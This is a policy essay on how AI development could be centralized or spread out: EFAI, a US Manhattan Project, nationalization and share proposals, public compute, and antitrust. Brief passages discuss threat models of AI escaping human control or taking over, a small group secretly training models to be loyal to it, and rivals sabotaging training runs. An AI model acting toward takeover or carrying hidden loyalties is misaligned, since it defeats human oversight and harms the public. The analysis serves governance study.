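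MacAskill has become less confident that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will be fairly modest and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for accepting the dangers of a monopoly.

### A laboratory for the middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, proposes a new multinational competitor. It is addressed to "bridge powers", countries with talented researchers and substantial computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The 29 researchers who wrote it include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who often warns about AI's dangers, and members of several safety organizations.

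The memo argues that bridge powers now face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, raise prices or cut off service. If they avoid foreign AI, their economies and armed forces fall behind. Open-weight models help, but their developers may restrict military or commercial use, and governments may block the release of the most capable ones.

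Pooling resources makes sense because a model costs the same to train whether one country uses it or seven. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025. Seven countries splitting that cost equally would each pay less than $1 billion. The leading cluster of chips would cost another $20.6 billion, though it could train many models.

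The partnership would have a few core facilities, and members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff. Its founders would decide whether to license its models, run them centrally or publish them. The partnership would not require anyone else to stop developing AI.

On December 2, 2026, seven European countries announced a laboratory along these lines. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission as founders of the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). EFAI will be a nonprofit that practices open science, and it will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chip designer AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. The countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours of public computing a year. Telecompaper's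 *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

Europe has larger AI projects too, but they are not single laboratories. Nineteen EU countries plan to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI, according to *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026). The EU also wants to build "gigafactories", very large data centers for training AI.

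### Whether a newcomer could reach the frontier

An international monopoly would start at the frontier if the United States joined, because it could hire the leading companies and stop their rivals, but the political agreement it needs would be hard to get. A new multinational competitor would need much less agreement, but it would have to catch up with the leading companies.

EFAI's computing budget is far too small to do this by scale. A hundred million GPU-hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. If they were all H100s at 40% of peak speed, they could do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is enough to train one model slightly above California's threshold, with nothing left for experiments. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were using about 350 times as much computing power. Newer chips would narrow the gap, but the companies are buying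 those too.

EFAI's starting budget is also too small. It is less than a fifth of the Oxford memo's estimate of what a single leading training run will cost in 2028, and that estimate may be too low. The memo's projection for 2026 was $1.1 billion, but it notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by then. Extending the memo's growth rate to 2030 gives about $38 billion, while MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A group of rich countries could pay $38 billion if they considered it urgent, but they could not easily pay $1 trillion.

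The gigafactories would make a bigger difference. The Oxford memo forecast five of them by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialized chips. One with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. But the EU was only inviting bids in July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*, 2026), so the memo's schedule looks unrealistic. A joint laboratory would also have to share the sites with other users.

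Abecassis and colleagues concede that bridge powers can't match American or Chinese investment in the short term. They would rely on better methods, citing DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came close to the leading models while spending less. Élysée similarly says EFAI aims to go beyond large language models and pursue research that investors find too slow and universities can't afford. A new approach could succeed where a smaller copy of OpenAI would fail. But it might not work, and if it did, richer companies could adopt it, especially since EFAI intends to publish openly.

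The memo's evidence on talent is weaker than it first appears. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the US and China, but that total includes people who left for American companies years ago. The memo suggests that good salaries and a responsible mission could bring them home.

EFAI's hardest problem may be time, because it will barely have opened when the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace human AI researchers. The Oxford memo itself warns that this ability would widen the gap between leaders and followers. EFAI is therefore unlikely to have a frontier general-purpose model in the next few years unless its governments provide far more computing power or the leading companies pause.

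### Why a successful competitor would spread power

If a European laboratory reached the frontier, it would add a developer without requiring any existing one to stop. It would also answer to different governments. Suppose a Polish hospital uses an American model and the US government orders the company to suspend foreign service. Switching to another American company may not help, because the same order could cover it. The hospital could use a Chinese model or an older open-weight one, but a European laboratory would give it a current model that neither the US nor the Chinese government could withdraw directly.

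The United States would keep some influence through chips. The Oxford memo acknowledges that computing power in practice means American-designed processors, and AMD's role in EFAI fits this. The Netherlands has influence in return through ASML.

Pooling concentrates some resources within Europe. Governments could divide the same chips among several start-ups or universities instead, and researchers who join EFAI may leave smaller laboratories. This concentration matters less if EFAI publishes its work, since the smaller laboratories could then use it.

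Someone who wants a monopoly to end the race would object that another frontier laboratory makes the race worse, because it adds an organization that might neglect safety and a set of weights that could be stolen. The memo expresses the hope that a responsible laboratory would push its rivals to behave better by competing for researchers who care about safety. This would require the laboratory to be good enough that rivals fear losing staff to it.

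Countries could also use a competitor to bargain for an international monopoly. MacAskill suggests that other democracies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" if the United States refused to share control. Airbus began as a European joint venture partly because its founders did not want an American monopoly on airliners, and it now has most of the market. If the threat worked, the democracies would gain shared control, but their competitor would lose its independence. Germany and the Netherlands are founders of EFAI and would also be founders of MacAskill's project. EFAI's present computing allowance would keep it well below his limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a laboratory large enough to challenge the American companies would need the project's permission to train its next model.

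## A single national project and government ownership of AI companies

An international laboratory needs a treaty, but one government could centralize AI at home with its own laws and money. People use "nationalization" for several different policies, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. A government could merge the leading laboratories into one project, give orders to companies that stay separate, or acquire their shares. Of these, only a merger necessarily reduces the number of developers.

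| Policy | Frontier developers | Owner of the chips | Who gains authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger into one project | One | The project, or the companies that supply it | The project's managers and the government |
| Government control of separate companies | As many as before | The same companies | The government |
| Government shareholding | As many as before | The same companies, with the government as part owner | Whoever votes the government's shares |

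### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and would decide to build one. He thought Chinese spies could steal from private companies too easily, and that private companies should not control a technology that could decide wars. He thought the government could effectively run the project through defense contracts or a joint venture with the laboratories and cloud companies, and did not expect it to buy them outright.

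That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. It wanted Congress to fund long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Department to give its highest priority rating to the companies' supplies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the plan as channeling AI chips into a desert compound full of top researchers. The paper opposes the idea, and its description goes further than the recommendation, since contracts with several companies would not require them to merge or move.

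Neither Aschenbrenner nor the commission spoke for an AI safety organization. The commission's stated purpose was to win a race.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The priority rating comes from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The act lets the president make companies accept defense orders and fill them before other orders. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) notes that the government can also use the act to make companies disclose what they can produce. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on large training runs. Another provision gives companies a defense against antitrust suits if they cooperate under a government-approved plan.

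These powers could quickly concentrate custody of AI chips. If a national project used priority orders to take half of the world's new AI chips for a year, it would end the year with about 30% of all AI compute, more than Google has. This is because chips less than a year old make up about three fifths of the total. Other companies could still train models, but with far fewer new chips.

But the act contains no procedure for forcing companies to merge, and its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A full merger would therefore require a new law or the companies' consent, and the Constitution would entitle owners to compensation for property the government took.

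### One Western project or several

The most careful comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. "Western" mostly means American here, and centralization means either merging the existing projects or shutting down all except the leader. Hadshar and Davidson ask how centralization would affect racing, theft and the concentration of power.

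A single project would have no American rival, so its managers would feel less pressure to skip safety work. But the gain might be small, because the government could instead regulate the race between companies, and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry also benefits safety, because companies look for flaws in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors.

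A single national project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling compute would speed up American development, and a longer lead would give the country more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. If the United States were nine months ahead and pooling saved it six months, its lead would grow to fifteen. But if China responded by merging its own laboratories and saved eight months, the lead would shrink to seven. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan. Pausing would also be politically hard for a project that Congress had funded to beat China, however far ahead it was.

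Pooling compute might not save much time. At the end of 2025, Google owned roughly as much AI compute as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were using, so merging all four would only about double what Google had. The gain would be smaller still because Anthropic rents some of its chips from Google. At the growth rate Epoch AI found for the world's compute, a doubling takes less than nine months.

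Like supporters of an international laboratory, Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project's weights to be harder to steal, partly because the project would have access to the government's best security. But the project would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, and if it were very large, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require them to have it.

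A supporter of merging the companies can reply that several companies are only as secure as the weakest of them. If five companies each have a 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. A single project would be safer unless its own risk were higher than 41%. But this calculation treats every theft as equally bad, and a thief who robbed the fifth-best company would get a weaker model.

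Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merger would remove the competitors who have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct. Without rivals, the project would not have to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would probably have worse AI. The project would also work more closely with the government, since a president can supervise one project far more easily than five.

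In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of the country. The group might secretly train the models to be loyal to it, and few outside experts would be able to notice. Bostrom points out that oversight of the original Manhattan Project was extremely limited. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until after President Roosevelt died.

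### The tentative case against merger, and the replies

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the laboratories would do more harm than good, though they call the overall effect very unclear. They expect China to speed up in response, which would cancel much of the safety benefit. They also think the government could regulate and protect several separate companies well enough. That leaves the concentration of power as the main effect of a merger.

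Rules could limit the danger. For example, they might allow the project to do only safety tests and the first stage of training, and require it to share models close to its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. But a project that became very powerful could ignore such rules. A company with competitors has a stronger reason to serve outsiders, because it needs customers to survive.

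They also reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs will drive out weaker developers but may leave more than one. If AGI cost $100 billion to build and earned $250 billion, two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit. To stop the leader from pulling too far ahead, governments could make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. (Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.)

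One serious reply concerns the risk of AI takeover, which Hadshar and Davidson put below 10%. If AI escapes human control, it hardly matters how many people would have shared power over it. If a merger cut the risk by a tenth, someone who puts it at 8% would see a reduction of less than one percentage point, which may not justify a greater danger of dictatorship. The merger looks much better to someone who puts the risk at 50%, because the same cut would be five points.

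Another reply is that every additional project is another chance to build a catastrophically misaligned AI. If each project has a 2% chance of doing so, five projects have almost a 10% chance. This assumes that their failures are independent, but companies that use similar methods are likely to make the same mistakes. A single project that trained five models would also have five chances to build a misaligned one. Merging the companies reduces this risk only if the merged project builds fewer dangerous models than the companies would have.

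A single national project run by a government bureaucracy could make progress much more slowly than competing companies. People who want more time for safety research would welcome that, but the commission wanted faster progress. A coalition for a merger would therefore include some people who hoped to speed AI up and others who hoped to slow it down, and at least one group would be disappointed.

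Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. This is a reason to be cautious about merging them, because a single project would depend heavily on whoever the president chose to run it. Several badly regulated companies would be dangerous too, but the government could fix its rules without first regaining control of the only laboratory.

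### Sabotage as a response to a bid for dominance

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google), and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) expect other countries to attack a national project before it succeeds. They argue that China would have reason to fear an American superintelligence, because it could kill everyone if the United States could not control it, and could leave China at America's mercy if the United States did control it.

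"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with espionage to find out what to target. It might then blackmail an employee into corrupting the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade a training run. If that failed, it could attack the data center's cooling or power supply over the internet, and as a last resort it could fire missiles. An underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and would still not be protected from hackers or disloyal staff.

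A private company close to superintelligence would also alarm China, and several companies racing toward it might be just as provocative as a merged project. But a government that announced a national project would make its intentions clearer, and a single enormous site would be easier to attack than data centers in many states.

The threat might not deter anyone. American companies have been trying to build superintelligence for years, and China has not said how close it would let them get. The attacker would also risk retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack and to let rivals inspect their data centers, so that nobody attacks one that only runs chatbots. Without these measures, a country could misjudge how far it could go before a rival attacked.

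### Widely held companies instead of a national project

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a national project would also be unfair to most of the world. He calculates that about 4.2% of the world's people live in the United States, so a nationalized project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. He would rather have private companies develop AGI, with shares that people and governments around the world could buy. Governments would regulate these companies but promise not to seize them. Rival countries would have less reason to sabotage a company they partly owned.

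Bostrom compares a national project with private ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal say in the national project, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 − 0.042), because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population and no one else would have a say. He estimates the coefficient for global stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, so private ownership is slightly more equal by this measure.

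Private ownership is less favorable to people without savings. A poor American would have a vote in a democratic national project but no shares in a private one. Most people in poor countries would have little influence over either, though Bostrom suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them.

Owning shares also does not guarantee power over a company. In one of Bostrom's examples, a company has three classes of stock, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If 90% of the shares are in the lowest class, 9% in the middle and 1% in the highest, the owners of that 1% have about 85% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes as well as profits to be widely distributed, but founders who already control their companies may not agree.

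Private ownership also does not guarantee a large number of developers. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. In the one-company version, governments could restrict competitors' access to chips and waive antitrust law so that the company could buy them out. That would reduce the number of frontier developers as much as a national project would, without making the government the owner. The version with several companies would be close to the present arrangement, and Anthropic moved closer to Bostrom's model by going public.

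### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can control companies without owning them, as the United States does with its arms industry. Lockheed Martin is a private company, but the government is its main customer, grants its employees security clearances, places officials in its factories and limits foreign ownership.

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to gain similar control over how it could use Anthropic's models. It wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. He then labeled the company a supply-chain risk to keep military contractors from using its models, and Anthropic sued.

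The threat worried other companies. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, relaying a story from the technology site The New Stack, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that he had thought about nationalization but that it didn't "seem super likely on the current trajectory". He favored a close partnership between governments and AI companies.

Invoking the act would have left Anthropic's ownership and the number of developers unchanged, but it could have given the Pentagon authority over what the company's models may do. The act is clearer about whose orders a company must fill first than about whether the government can make a company remove limits from its product. The dispute also supports Hadshar and Davidson's point about independence. A private company could refuse, although the Pentagon could buy from its rivals instead. If a single national project had replaced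 all the companies, nobody outside the government could have refused.

### Half the stock, or five percent

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, says a seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders's main concerns are jobs, privacy, mental health and the power of billionaires, though he also wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

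The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI, including data centers, computing infrastructure and models above a compute threshold that the Commerce Department would update each year. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that a company such as Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest. The two businesses could not share directors or own each other's stock.

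Sanders promises more than $1,000 a year for every American. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about that much per person. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because private shareholders would own the other half and receive equal dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledges that many of them are not yet profitable. The bill would ban using the fund to bail them out.

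The bill would concentrate authority over all the laboratories without closing any of them. One commission would hold half the votes in companies that are supposed to compete, including those that own most of the country's AI chips. The commission could slow them all down without the antitrust problem that companies face when they agree among themselves to slow down. It could also discourage them from competing on price, since a customer who switched from OpenAI to Anthropic would only move money between two of the fund's investments. The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

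President Trump has also shown interest in public ownership. On June 5 he said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would make the public their partner. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Altman then suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). As of early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

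Trump's administration has pursued government ownership in other industries. According to Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, the administration demanded 10% of the chipmaker Intel in place of a Biden-era grant and has announced deals for shares in more than two dozen companies. Wilkins and Tucker support public ownership but complain that the public had almost no part in these decisions.

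An ordinary 5% stake would give the government a share of the profits but few votes. A "golden share" carries special rights whatever its size, so it can give the government much more control. The administration used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The terms of a deal with OpenAI would therefore matter more than the percentage.

### Calls to take the companies over

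Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the government to take full ownership of the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he argues that a handful of rich men cannot be trusted with a technology that threatens people's jobs, freedom and possibly lives. When readers mistook his proposal for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He proposed using the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

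The act would not be enough because it no longer authorizes the government to requisition property. Congress could pass a new law, but confiscation without payment would face a strong constitutional challenge. Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming embedded in what he calls the Security State. Federal ownership would give that state more control over AI unless Congress separated the companies from the military and intelligence agencies.

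*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, proposes that the government turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors decide they are worthless. Schneier and Sanders think this could happen because frontier models are expensive and lose their value within months. Nationalization could then leave more developers than the market would, as long as the government kept the two laboratories separate, because it would save companies that might otherwise disappear.

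The supporters of these proposals for public ownership were a socialist senator, a Republican president, the head of OpenAI and writers worried about corporate power. Most of them cared more about money, jobs or democratic control than about misaligned AI, and none of the proposals came from an AI safety organization.

### Objections to public ownership

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, opposes every version in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer argues that officials would choose which companies and technical methods to support, and that companies would compete for political favor instead of customers. He expects that innovation would suffer and that America would lose its advantage over countries that already plan their economies.

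His main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. The board protected existing airlines so thoroughly that Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter appointed to run it, concluded that the only solution was to abolish it. This is good evidence against letting officials decide who may enter a market, as a licensing agency or a single national project would. It is weaker evidence about government shareholding, since the board did not own the airlines.

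Thierer also fears for free speech. People increasingly get information from AI, so a government with influence over AI companies could shape what the public reads. He notes that the head of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their news coverage. But those broadcasters are privately owned, as Anthropic was when the Pentagon threatened it, so keeping the government from owning shares in AI companies would remove only one of its means of pressuring them.

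David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and said that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency should fear a central government AI even more (Fortune (2026)). He nevertheless wrote that he could almost support Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives, whom he blames for frightening the public with predictions of mass unemployment. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, whereas this warning concerned the state's power over companies.

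Government ownership could also create a conflict of interest. According to Leddy, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the federal government could not remain neutral if it owned AI companies while also buying from them, taxing them and investigating them. Under Sanders's plan, a safety rule that reduced the companies' value by 10% would cost a $7 trillion fund $700 billion. The bill ties the annual payment to the fund's market value, so voters would have a personal reason to oppose the slowdown that Sanders wants them to be able to choose.

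## Public computing power and antitrust remedies

Government shareholdings would leave the biggest AI companies as large as before. Other critics of those companies want to spread computing power more widely, by creating public compute or by using competition law to reduce the companies' control over chips and cloud services.

### Concentration as the harm itself

Export controls and reporting rules take advantage of the small number of compute suppliers, which leaves a government with fewer companies to watch. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), a report from the policy research group AI Now Institute, argues that this concentration is itself harmful.

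A start-up that wants to train a model usually can't afford a data center, so it rents computing power from a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. All three also sell AI models, so the start-up's supplier is also its competitor. The supplier can charge more than it could if customers had alternatives, earning extra income that economists call a rent. It can also favor its own models, or offer cheap computing in return for a stake in the start-up. An outage at one supplier disrupts everyone who depends on it. Vipra and Myers West worry most that control of compute adds to the economic and political power of companies that already dominate the technology industry.

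Small customers are more likely to overpay for cloud computing than OpenAI is, because cloud companies have given leading laboratories deep discounts to win market share. Nvidia's advantage comes partly from CUDA, the software that most AI programmers use to run their work on its chips. A company that switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite its code and retrain its staff.

AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) defends this diagnosis against the objection that DeepSeek's cheap models suggest a newcomer could manage with less compute. It argues that the best models still take enormous amounts. Cheaper AI also means more people use it, and the cloud companies earn money from that use.

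By 2026, AI Now was at least as worried about debt. In June, Sarah Myers West told the Senate Banking Committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Myers West (2026) also criticizes circular deals, such as Nvidia's 2025 announcement that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill new data centers with Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI's revenue falls short, its suppliers lose a customer and an investment at once. Myers West argues that federal loans and land for data centers already amount to a bailout.

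AI Now has also published a toolkit for states and cities that want to stop data center expansion. ILSR, an antimonopoly group that supports local businesses, similarly argues in *Data Centers and the AI Monopoly Race* (2026) that the building boom has reinforced the power of the technology giants. This makes public compute awkward for both groups, because most governments that want more of it have to build or rent more data centers.

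### Four public programs

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connects American researchers and teachers with computing power, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center that will make the program permanent. The pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* reports that the award pays for running the program but not for buying infrastructure. NAIRR will therefore keep relying on machines owned by universities, federal agencies and companies.

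California has not yet built CalCompute, its planned public cloud cluster. SB 53, which also imposes reporting duties on frontier developers, requires a 14-member consortium to design it. The state must report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, on the cluster's costs, governance and conditions of use. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, said in spring 2026 that the legislature had appropriated no money and that the consortium could not form until it did. The state's register still listed no report in August.

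The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource, with a budget of about £300 million, already serves British researchers and some smaller companies. Its largest computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. The government plans to expand the resource 20-fold by 2030.

The European Union's plan is much bigger. On July 30, 2026, it invited bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories, four medium-sized and three large. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a preliminary briefing from the EU body that buys supercomputers, set minimum sizes. A medium site would open with 25,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 75,000, while a large one would grow from 40,000 to 100,000. Seven sites of minimum size would together have 220,000 at first and 600,000 when complete.

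The EU would contribute up to €5 billion to the AI gigafactories, national governments would match it, and private investors would provide at least €20 billion more. But Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the EU has committed only about €1 billion so far. Most of the rest depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Bidding for the large sites closed on December 3. The deadline for the medium sites is now February 4, 2027, because some governments needed more time to approve their share, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

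| Program | H100-equivalents | Public money | Users | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | About 5,000 in the pilot | $35 million for operations | US researchers and educators | Running |
| CalCompute | None | None by spring 2026 | Undecided | Design report due in January |
| UK AI Research Resource | About 5,400 in its largest machine | £300 million | UK researchers, some small companies | Running |
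| EU gigafactories | At least 220,000, then 600,000 | Up to €10 billion | Researchers, public bodies, companies | Bidding |

The figure for NAIRR comes from the UC CalCompute Coalition, which considers it far too small for the country's needs.

### What public machines could train

If NAIRR's 5,000 H100s were all in one place and ran at 40% of peak speed, they could train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about five weeks. A run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 19 months. In practice, many researchers share the machines. NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 projects. If all of them had run at once, each would have had about six chips.

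Six H100s running for a year could train a model with 7 billion parameters on almost 2 trillion tokens. Researchers could use that much computing power to study how small models learn, or to adapt and test open-weight models. They would need far more to repeat a frontier company's experiments at full scale.

A large gigafactory could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, or in 12 weeks using only the public's share of its computing time, which would be at most about a third. A European university or start-up could then train a model that California would regulate as a frontier model, if other public users were willing to wait.

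Private companies build much larger data centers. The largest AI data center had 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record doubles every seven months. At that pace it would have reached about 1.6 million in November 2026, more than 300 times the size of the NAIRR pilot and nearly three times that of all seven gigafactories combined, once built to their minimum size. The current record holder is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

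The gap will probably be wider when the gigafactories open. Even if the EU selects the winners in early 2027, they will have up to 18 months to begin operating. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that by late 2027 the largest training run could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, the same number that 25 large gigafactories would hold. The gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI compute, but public compute on this scale would mostly help people who study, adapt and use AI.

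### Separation, equal access and interoperability

Antitrust remedies aim to change how companies use the chips they already have. Google is a good example because it designs chips, rents them out, develops Gemini and owns part of Anthropic, a competitor that uses Google's cloud.

The strictest remedy is structural separation. If Congress banned cloud companies from developing models, Google would have to give up either its cloud business or Google DeepMind. Under a broad ban, Google might also have to sell its stake in Anthropic. One precedent dates from 1906, when Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railroad that owned coal mines could charge other mines ruinous rates.

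An equal-access duty would let Google keep both businesses but require it to offer Anthropic the same chips at the same price as its own researchers. Regulators would find this harder to enforce than a separation, because Google could obey the price rule and still give its own researchers earlier access to new chips or better engineering support.

Interoperability rules would help a cloud customer such as Anthropic move its software and data to another provider without rebuilding them. A similar rule for chips might require Nvidia to make CUDA work with competitors' hardware. Merger review would apply only if Google tried to buy Anthropic or increase its influence over the company.

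Vipra and Myers West recommend all these tools, as well as action against companies that force customers to buy hardware and software together. They would also separate cloud services from chip design, which could backfire. Google developed its TPUs, the most serious competition to Nvidia, for its own data centers. A separate TPU company might sell more chips to other clouds, but it would lose its guaranteed customer, and Nvidia could end up stronger.

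Separating cloud companies from AI laboratories also has a drawback. OpenAI took Microsoft's money, and DeepMind sold itself to Google, largely because they could not pay for enough compute. Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market, but a new laboratory can't, and it might never get started without a cloud company's investment.

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for such remedies in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argue that the first two layers resemble railroads and electricity networks. These layers are so expensive to build that there may never be many competitors, so Narechania and Sitaraman would regulate them as utilities, with separation and equal-access rules. These rules would apply before anyone proves misconduct, whereas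 in ordinary antitrust enforcement a government must usually show that a company broke the law or that a merger would harm competition. Narechania and Sitaraman also favor a public option, a government cloud that competes with the private ones.

### What competition authorities have done

Authorities have studied these markets for years without changing them much. Their most important intervention came in December 2021, before ChatGPT's release, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's rivals also use. Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later.

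In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The labs had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The investors gained rights to a share of revenue or profits, and some had a say in the labs' decisions or access to sensitive information. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for labs to switch cloud providers and for other start-ups to get compute, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

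After winning its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department asked the court in November 2024 to make Google, which is also a cloud provider, sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic, one of those companies, objected that this would hurt competition by cutting off its funding, and the department dropped the request in March 2025. The judge's final remedy banned exclusive deals to distribute Google's Gemini app but did not cover its cloud business or its investments.

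Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same partnerships and concluded that it could not review them as mergers. It found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Merger law is poorly suited to these deals because a cloud company can gain a great deal from a laboratory it doesn't control. The CMA was tougher on the cloud market. In July 2025 its investigation found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British spending on cloud services, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched providers each year. It recommended a further investigation that could lead to special rules for both companies.

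The European Union has gone furthest on interoperability. Its Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the Digital Markets Act, its law for the most powerful digital platforms. But the Commission has been lenient about chips and their software. In 2024 it let Nvidia buy Run:ai, which makes software for sharing work among many chips, after finding that customers would still have compatible alternatives.

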